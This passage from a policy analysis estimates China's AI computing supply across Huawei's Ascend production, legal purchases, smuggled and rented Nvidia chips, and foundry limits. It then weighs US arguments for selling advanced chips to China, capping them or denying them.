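Huawei has responded by designing one version of the Ascend 950 for slower memory. Epoch AI believes that this version, the 950PR, uses something close to the memory in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware lists it as HBM. Huawei designs the memory itself but has not said who makes it. The memory moves only 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so the 950PR could read a 70-gigabyte model 23 times a second, less than half as often as an H100. That makes it poor at writing answers but reasonable for processing long documents. Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it planned to release at the end of 2026 with a memory speed of 4 trillion bytes a second.

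### Half the power of an H100

Both versions of the Ascend 950 perform about 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The gap is wider with Nvidia's newer B300, which performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the 950. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin chips.

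Huawei may narrow that gap sooner than it had planned. In September 2026 it moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei says each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the one before. If so, Rubin would be about nine times as powerful as the 960DT. The earlier launch date is little indication of how many chips Huawei can deliver.

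SMIC's next process will contribute little to these gains. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could fit about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly 20% more than N+3. Huawei will therefore need larger dies or more of them in each package, which uses more wafers and brings back the yield problem. Huawei plans to stack processor dies in its AI chips from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

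Huawei also connects more chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new Huawei system will join up to 8,192. This makes weak chips more useful for running very large models, but it doesn't increase Huawei's supply of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. That matters less in China, where power is plentiful.

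Huawei's chips are still worse for training models than for running them. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's chips. But DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

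### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each chip. The last column of the table shows Epoch AI's unit counts multiplied by the chips' specifications.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 327,000 |
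| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which puts Huawei's total at 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is still only 6%. McGuire had earlier reached a similar result by assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. Even then, Huawei's computing power would equal only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

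Without foreign memory, Huawei would lose the 910Cs and a quarter of the 950DTs. The rest comes to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's better-known figure of around 1% through 2028 is stricter, because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out the 950PR. It breaks the gap into two parts, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

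2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

Nvidia would make nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. China's memory supply improves a great deal over those two years, but rapid improvements in Nvidia's chips offset much of the gain.

The forecast depends on several assumptions. CXMT raises its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. A finished chip appears five months after the memory wafer enters production. SMIC and the packaging companies always keep up, so memory remains the only limit.

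Some of these assumptions are generous to Huawei. If CXMT is only now starting limited production of HBM3E and XMC has not confirmed any, the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks too high. Removing all of those chips would lower Huawei's share of Nvidia's output from 3.8% to about 3.3%. The choice of measure matters more. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

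Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese designers in 2026. That is less than 5% of what Nvidia makes.

### Why the market shares look stronger

According to IDC, Chinese designers supplied 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025. Combined with IDC's counts for Nvidia and AMD, that share implies about 1.6 million Chinese-designed chips. This total is hard to reconcile at first with the output of a company that makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

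The figures differ mainly because IDC measures sales in China, where the US government has barred Nvidia's best products, while Epoch AI compares worldwide production. Inside China, the 41% may understate Chinese designers' share of computing power. If all 2.2 million Nvidia cards in IDC's count had been H20s, they would have provided about 330,000 H100-equivalents. The 653,000 Ascend 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship that year would have provided almost 500,000. A count of official shipments probably misses most smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, which would change the comparison again.

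Market share figures also classify chips by brand. A 910C counts as Chinese even if TSMC made its dies and Samsung made its memory, as was the case for one 910C in a teardown cited by Epoch AI. IDC's figure therefore measures how well Chinese designers' chips sell, not how much China can manufacture.

Chinese designers' share of the market can rise without any growth in production. If they had sold 1.6 million chips again the next year and foreign companies had sold none, their share would have gone from 41% to 100% while the total supply fell by more than half. A forecast that Nvidia's share in China will fall therefore doesn't by itself imply that Chinese production will grow. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years.

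Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business earned that much about every ten days in the quarter to October. Some of Huawei's growth comes from scarcity, which raises prices but does not add computing power. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, and Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

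### The case for faster growth

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei alone made 800,000, though largely with foreign parts. Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese memory would support at most 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI's figure is higher, at 990,000, because Huawei found a use for slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

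Chinese memory makers also have plenty of money. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, helped by a worldwide memory shortage, and raised another 57.9 billion yuan when it listed its shares in July. Its planned factories could take it past 600,000 wafers a month, twice its present capacity. Better yields would raise output sooner. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, it would get almost three times as many working stacks from the same wafers.

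Advanced manufacturing is also spreading beyond SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on government orders, and several companies linked to Huawei are preparing their own factories. Nikkei's sources gave a national target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The second target is very ambitious for an industry that may have started 2026 making fewer than 20,000 a month.

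Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei might make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The scenario assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei's output would be at least 13 times its 2026 level and more than half of what Nvidia is making now, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China could therefore have enough domestic chips by 2030 to do everything its developers do today, and still have far less computing power available for new models than American companies.

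Chinese state media are more optimistic. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes an industry analyst who says the gap with the leading foreign companies "is no longer wide" and points to Chinese lithography machines. However, the new model shown in November was a dry machine, and SMIC's 7-nanometre work needs immersion machines, which shine the light through a layer of water to draw finer lines. In the same article, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

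### Foreign machines in Chinese factories

China's own foundries are still full of foreign equipment, including ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines. According to Patel and colleagues, China could still buy one capable model, the NXT:1980, as of September 2025, even for some of SMIC's plants. Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American restrictions months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the delays to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. It has also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign designs.

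China also depends on foreign suppliers for memory and chip stacking. CXMT could still get the Japanese machines that make the vertical connections in HBM. For LogicFolding, Huawei's partners need equipment to thin, align and bond wafers, and Epoch AI lists Japan's DISCO, Austria's EV Group and the Dutch company Besi among the main makers. US export controls don't cover most of these machines. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first six months of that year.

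Losing this equipment would hurt China more slowly than losing TSMC or Samsung. SMIC and CXMT could keep using their current machines until their spare parts ran out, or longer if Chinese companies learned to make the parts. The loss would first disrupt their expansion plans, on which the forecasts of faster growth depend.

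## Adding up the routes and comparing them

In spring 2026, Chinese users had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, according to an estimate by ChinaTalk. They rented more than a third of it abroad. The rest was inside China, and about half of that came from American-designed chips.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
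| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The legal purchases include about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s, that Chinese customers bought before the first controls in October 2022. No licensed H200s had arrived in time for the count. ChinaTalk sorts chips by designer, so the dies that TSMC made for Huawei count as Chinese.

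The interval for the total is too wide. The four lower limits add up to 1.75 million and the four upper limits to 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have just added the limits together. The total would be as low as 1.75 million only if all four estimates were far too high at once. But the separate intervals for diversion and rental rest on so many guesses that they may be too narrow.

### How firm the rental figure is

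Rental is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known cluster or group of clusters. The range is narrow for INF Tech, because reporters know how many racks it uses in Jakarta, and wide for ByteDance's use of Oracle's cluster in Johor. ChinaTalk based its ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia on tender documents and press reports. It then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered deals, and repeated the calculation many times with random values from each range.

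*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,500 H100s, so 30 deals of that size would account for ChinaTalk's whole estimate.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits for China's rentals. Companies around the world bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s between 2022 and 2025. King subtracted chips that their owners do not rent out, chips sold to China and chips reserved for American AI developers, leaving an upper limit of about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower limit, which counts only Chinese rentals reported in the press, is 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. But this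 assumes that reporters have found nearly every deal, which seems unlikely because the cloud companies refuse to discuss their Chinese customers.

The Institute for Progress also gave a lower estimate than ChinaTalk. In October 2026, it put rentals at 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year, compared with ChinaTalk's 36%. The dates differ, but ChinaTalk's figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

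### The estimate from the demand side

The day after the first estimate, a second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same total by a different method. Its writer, who had not seen the other result, asked how much computing the known uses of AI in China require:

1. Running finished models takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. Companies that build models into their own software account for about 50,000 of these, and some 300 million casual chatbot users for only about 1,000.
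2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100-equivalents.
3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. If each training chip provides 2,336 useful hours a year, that requires another 128,000.
4. These add up to about 558,000. If only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

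The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last step multiplies everything by five, a factor based on conversations and common opinion. If the assumed percentage were 10% instead of 20%, the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The method also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. The chips in use average about 271,000 H100-equivalents, with 237,000 running models and 34,000 training them. The training figure is 298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

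A ChinaTalk reader suggested a better check. In a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, an official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16-bit precision. The official's figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. The 16-bit result is fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's first three categories give for chips inside China.

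### American designs and Taiwanese dies

ChinaTalk does not calculate what share of the total comes from American-designed chips, but its figures are enough to do so. All the chips that Chinese users bought legally, smuggled or rented count as American designs:

All chips: (460,000 + 452,000 + 1,026,000) ÷ 2,842,000 = 68%

Inside China: (460,000 + 452,000) ÷ 1,816,000 = 50%

TSMC's share is higher, because it also made dies for Huawei. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together equal about 701,000 H100s. If TSMC made every die in them, the shares become:

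All chips: (1,938,000 + 701,000) ÷ 2,842,000 = 93%

Inside China: (912,000 + 701,000) ÷ 1,816,000 = 89%

The die counts are consistent with this. The finished chips contain 1.9 million dies, so Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million if a quarter of both types failed in packaging. The higher estimate of TSMC's deliveries, 2.9 million, would have been enough. If TSMC delivered only 2 million, the lower estimate, SMIC would have had to make about half a million dies, and TSMC's shares would fall to 88% and 81%.

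TSMC probably did not make them all. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was already using dies from both foundries in 2025, so 93% is best read as an upper estimate. But it could also be slightly too low, because the calculation treats all the other Chinese designers' chips as made in China, although Samsung and TSMC made some of the early ones.

The table repeats the calculation with one figure changed at a time.

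| Assumption | Total, in millions | American designs, all | American designs, inside China | Plus all Ascends, all | Plus all Ascends, inside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's figures | 2.84 | 68% | 50% | 93% | 89% |
| 660,000 diverted (Epoch AI) | 3.05 | 70% | 55% | 93% | 90% |
| 670,000 rented (King) | 2.49 | 64% | 50% | 92% | 89% |
| 600,000 H200s admitted from Hong Kong | 3.44 | 74% | 63% | 94% | 92% |

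The shares for all chips change little because American designs dominate under every assumption. The share inside China depends much more on how many chips are diverted, ranging from 45% to 70% across Epoch AI's 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million diverted chips.

Trade records offer some evidence on diversion that doesn't depend on indictments. A September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but two countries' customs records often differ for ordinary trade too. The gap makes a very small total for diversion harder to believe, but it doesn't show whether 452,000 or 660,000 is closer.

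The H200s in Hong Kong would increase the computing power inside mainland China by a third, but for now they add nothing. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong, where most licensed chips have to stay, cannot power them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. The last row of the table also adds chips from November to a total from the spring, and Chinese designers have delivered more chips since then.

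### What the single unit hides

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Other estimates of China's share are much lower because they count different sets of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5%, but leaves out diverted and rented chips. A later Epoch AI analysis, based mainly on customs records, finds that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. That is close to the 9% implied by ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country.

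None of these percentages accounts for how powerful each chip is. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, with its best ones packed into a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, most of them weak and old. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because a group of many weak chips has to send more of its data over the network. In a server with eight B200s, the chips can read 64 trillion bytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 trillion with each other.

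China's domestic stock looks more like the second country's. ChinaTalk's counts imply that China has about 4.8 million chips inside its borders, which together provide 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 0.38 each. If the rented chips were all B200s, fewer than 450,000 would provide the other million H100-equivalents. B200s can also process 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit numbers. Older chips can't do this, and the H100-equivalent measure doesn't include it. The rented chips therefore probably matter more for training new models than their 36% share suggests.

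### The five routes side by side

The routes differ in how easily a government can close them and in what happens to chips that have already arrived.

| Route | Who decides | What law reaches it | How fast a government can stop it | Do delivered chips keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened chips | Nvidia and AMD, within BIS limits; Chinese officials, who can tell companies not to buy | US performance limits and licensing | Days | Yes |
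| Licensed H200s | BIS, Nvidia and Chinese officials | The January 2026 rule and Chinese import permits | Days | Yes |
| Diverted servers | Smugglers and their customers | US export law; local laws on permits and false declarations | Months or years, case by case | Yes, without Nvidia's support |
| Chips rented abroad | The operator and, for large rentals since November 2026, BIS | The November 2026 rule, except for chips in the United States | New supply at once; existing rentals by February 17, 2027 | Yes, but the Chinese customer can lose access |
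| Dies made for Huawei | The front company and TSMC | The foreign direct product rule and the foundry due diligence rule | Weeks after discovery | Yes |

Governments have the most control over legal sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews H200 applications case by case, so it can stop approving them without changing the rule, and Chinese customs officials halted the first shipments on their own. The two hidden routes took far longer to close. TSMC had delivered at least 2 million dies before the Huawei orders were discovered.

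Rental is the only route where a government can take computing power away from Chinese users after the chips are running, because the November 2026 rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If BIS refused every licence and all operators complied, Chinese users could lose up to 36% of ChinaTalk's total, though they would keep the models they had already trained. The loss would be smaller by the amount they rent in the United States or in amounts below the threshold.

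Tan writes that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so an operator that obeys the February deadline could lose most of a contract's value. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so it could still soften the rule before the deadline.

### Did the H20 ban push buyers to other routes?

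Critics of export controls often argue that closing one route sends buyers to another. How far that happens depends on whether the other routes can supply more chips, and whether those chips suit the same work. The best test so far is the period from April to July 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. Buyers could turn instead to smugglers, Huawei or data centres abroad.

The $1 billion worth of chips that smugglers reportedly sold during the ban provided roughly 15,000 H100-equivalents of computing power a month, about as much as Nvidia's H20 sales had. That does not by itself show that smuggling increased. In Epoch AI's model, about a third of the 159,000 H100-equivalents diverted in 2024, before the ban, arrived in the last quarter, or about 17,500 a month. The two monthly figures are not strictly comparable, because the modelled one covers all smuggling, while the $1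 billion covers only sales that reporters could trace. Epoch AI's own estimate for the ban is not evidence of an increase either, because the model assumes that sellers could handle larger volumes in those months.

Prices suggest that the smuggled chips mostly served a different purpose. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for about 1.5 million H20s, or roughly $12,000 each. The smuggled chips cost about $42,000 each, but most were far more powerful:

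| | H20s | Smuggled during the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $12,000 | $42,000 |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $80,000 | $23,000 |
| Price per trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth | $3,000 | about $7,000 |

Even before the ban, smuggled chips were much cheaper than H20s per unit of arithmetic capacity, which limits training. A company willing to buy from smugglers therefore had little reason to wait for the ban before buying smuggled chips to train models. But H20s cost less than half as much per unit of memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip generates answers. Nvidia had been selling about 100,000 H20s a month, while smugglers sold about 8,000 chips. The smuggled chips matched the H20s in total arithmetic capacity but supplied only about an eighth of the memory bandwidth.

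The end of the ban provides more direct evidence of substitution. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the ban in July, as would be expected if some buyers had turned to smuggled chips only because of it. It is unclear whether demand for smuggled chips recovered after the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new computing power in China, mainly because Nvidia's sales collapsed. Huawei could substitute for little of that lost supply because its output that year depended on stocks of TSMC dies and foreign memory that it had built up before the ban. More orders could raise the price of an Ascend chip but do little to increase the number Huawei made.

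The evidence on rentals is harder to interpret. Reports of the largest deals came after the ban, with INF Tech in November 2025, Tencent in December and ByteDance in March 2026. But by then Nvidia was also shipping many more Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could never legally buy. And companies used H20s largely to answer Chinese users' questions, the work that China's data rules make hardest to move abroad.

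A second test came in 2026, when the Chinese government held back the H200. Some buyers turned to intermediaries or to weaker workstation cards, but the price of an H200 server still tripled in a year, and CNA reports that sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. Prices should not have risen so far if other routes could easily have supplied more, although more expensive memory and growing demand for AI also pushed them up.

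In these episodes, substitution appears to be partial. Buyers look for other routes, but each route has limited supply, and buyers pay more for chips that may suit their work less well.

The November 2026 rule will be a third test. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States, and the rule leaves that option open. According to Patel and colleagues, ByteDance had already trained its Seed models on an American cloud by September 2025. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have generally avoided the United States because its government can monitor them more easily there. Monitoring may deter them less once the alternative is having no Blackwell chips.

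### What a limit at the foundry can and cannot change

Every chip in ChinaTalk's total has already left the foundry. The amount available to Chinese users a year later depends on three things:

future stock = present stock − chips retired or withdrawn + chips added

A limit at TSMC affects only the last term, and only after a delay. TSMC takes about three months to turn a wafer into a finished processor, and a server maker then has to build and deliver the machine. The limit doesn't affect chips already in warehouses, such as the H200s in Hong Kong.

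Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last about 20 months after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which shows how long the delay can be. Advance warning makes the delay longer. Chinese buyers stocked up on high-bandwidth memory before the controls on it took full effect, buying early what they would have bought later, and the controls couldn't affect memory they already had.

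Installed chips also stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Older generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. If Hopper chips follow that pattern, the H800s and smuggled H100s in China will soon be too old for the largest training runs, but they can run finished models for longer. ChinaTalk does not account for chips that have broken down, and no reliable count of those exists.

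Even so, China's share of the world's AI computing power would fall quickly if its stock stopped growing. At the end of 2025, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China were about 9% of the world total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million in 2026. If China added nothing that year, its share would fall to about 4%. The roughly 1.1 million that Chinese designers may produce in 2026 would bring it to less than 7%, and some of those chips still depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects memory supply to remain Huawei's main constraint until about 2028.

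Existing services would keep running after such a limit, which would affect new users and new models first. According to ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, the world's use of AI, measured in the text that models process, has been growing about fivefold a year. If China's use grew that fast from its present 237,000 H100-equivalents, within a year it would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents working around the clock to run finished models. That is about two thirds of the AI computing power now in China, and it doesn't include training new models.

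## Whether to sell, deny or refuse: the arguments about dependence

People who agree that China depends on foreign-made AI chips still disagree about what to do. Nvidia wants to keep selling so that Chinese developers stay on its technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed in August 2025 allowing sales of only those chips that are slightly better than China's own. McGuire and others would keep advanced chips out of China. The Chinese government restricts purchases because it doesn't want to rely on American suppliers.

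### Selling to keep Chinese developers on American technology

Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November 2026, made the case to members of Congress for selling chips to China on December 1. He argued in *‘I take full responsibility’* that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale", from which to develop rival standards and spread Chinese influence abroad. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up the lead to China. He also argued that the US government can better control who gets the most advanced technology if the world builds its AI on American chips.

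Selling Nvidia's chips to China could hold the country back in two ways. Money that Chinese companies spend on those chips doesn't go to Huawei, and engineers who write for Nvidia's CUDA don't improve Huawei's software. US officials who approved sales of the H20 and H200 relied on the second argument. Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted", and Jeffrey Kessler spoke of strengthening the American technology ecosystem.

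Chinese companies reportedly ordered 2 million H200s, which would have cost $54 billion, four and a half times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, rejected the idea in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that chip sales give it "a big boost" in the meantime. Both Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest, since Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

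Huang has sometimes weakened his own case. In May 2026 he said that China "obviously has all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If that were true, selling China more chips would do little to make it dependent, though the orders for H200s and workstation cards suggest otherwise.

The comparison with 5G is also weak for now, because Huawei could make enough network equipment to supply much of the world but cannot make enough AI chips for China. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Contrary to Huang, he argues that if Chinese companies could buy H200s, China could spare more of Huawei's chips for export. Huang said in May that Huawei was already exporting its technology, but gave no quantities.

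Nvidia has since moved towards its critics. In a statement of November 30, 2026, it accepted that Congress and the administration should decide which chips may go to "countries of concern", and how many. It also backed a law to give BIS clear authority over remote access, though it had earlier warned customers about the legal risks of such a bill. Three days later, Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a shorter version of his case that left out the argument about Huawei (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He may have cut that argument only for length, but he also told the senators that he had not clearly seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics until recently.

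### Selling only slightly better chips

Moolenaar accepted part of Nvidia's argument. As chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he wrote to Lutnick that sales can help keep China reliant on American hardware, but that even moderately better chips would help Chinese AI developers compete with American ones. He therefore wanted to base the export limit on what China can make rather than on what American companies can make.

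He called this a rolling technical threshold. Every year the intelligence agencies would assess China's chips, and BIS would allow sales of chips no more than marginally better than the best one China could "produce domestically at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would compare chips by TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of their links to other chips.

The letter does not define "marginally", and its limit could have odd results. China's leading chip at the time was Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,000. A limit just above that would have let Nvidia sell a chip with five times the H20's TPP of 2,368. It might also have ruled out the H20 itself, because the H20's memory is about 25% faster than the 910C's.

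The word "domestically" causes another problem, because TSMC may have made most of the dies in the 910C. If BIS had disregarded that chip, the limit would have depended on a weaker one. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has a TPP of about 8,000, still well above the licensing threshold of 4,800.

To prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", Moolenaar added a cap on quantity. China's total computing power, counting both its own production and the chips sold to it, would stay at or below 10% of the American total. Suppose that two thirds of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 go to the United States. Applied to that year's new chips, the cap would work out as follows:

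10% × 15.3 million − 1.1 million made by Chinese designers ≈ 430,000

That is less than the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Chips from other American designers would raise the allowance somewhat. But if BIS also counted diverted chips, which the letter leaves out, another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would use up the whole allowance. If the cap applied to every chip already installed, China would probably have exceeded it before the year began.

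BIS would also need to know how many chips China makes. The letter relies on the Commerce Department's forecast for Huawei in 2025, which was a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. An error of that size would have let in far more foreign chips than Moolenaar intended.

The letter proposes the same performance limit for rented chips. American cloud companies would check their Chinese customers, keep records of each job and turn away military users and anyone trying to train a leading model. In November 2026, by contrast, BIS limited the total computing power at a data centre rather than the performance of each chip.

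Advocates of stricter controls answered that China would not cooperate. Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await ‘diffusion rule’ successor* (2025) quotes an objection to seeking an "easily controllable dependency that China desperately wants to avoid". The proposal is especially vulnerable to this objection because Chinese officials can easily tell companies to do without a chip that is only slightly better than Huawei's.

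### Denying advanced chips

McGuire argues that China will not be able to replace American chips for years, so each one sold adds to what Chinese developers can do. His main example assumes that Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. That would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote.

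BIS approved sales of at most 1 million H200s, a third of McGuire's 3 million. But even that many would have nearly doubled the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese designers were expected to produce in 2026, so his argument holds on a smaller scale.

His forecasts for Huawei have proved slightly low. His central forecast was that it would make 1 million chips in 2026, and it shipped 572,000 in the first half. He also expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 until late 2027, but Huawei has since brought its Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of that year. Even with these changes, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia.

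A ban covers only legal sales, which is a harder problem for this position. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that Chinese users obtained more than three times as much computing power by smuggling and renting as by buying foreign chips legally. Banning the H200 without restricting large rentals would have cut off one of the smaller sources of computing power.

Those who favour selling AI chips to China and those who favour denying them both need the controls on chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that these controls were crucial to the American lead, which "has to be sustained", The Korea Times reports. The controls also matter to those who want China to depend on Nvidia, because that dependence would end once SMIC and CXMT could make enough good chips and memory.

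### The Chinese government's case for refusing

The Chinese government's instructions to companies show its position most clearly. In late 2025 it reportedly barred ByteDance from using more Nvidia chips in new data centres, and state purchasing lists favoured Huawei and Cambricon, according to Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025).

American policy gives the Chinese government good reasons to refuse American chips. The US government changed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025 and restricted rentals a year later. A company that relied on these supplies would have had to change its plans each time. American supporters of sales have also said openly that they hope to make China dependent on American chips. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial research firm Gavekal, compared their approach to a drug dealer's, saying that once the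 Chinese are hooked, "we have power over them".

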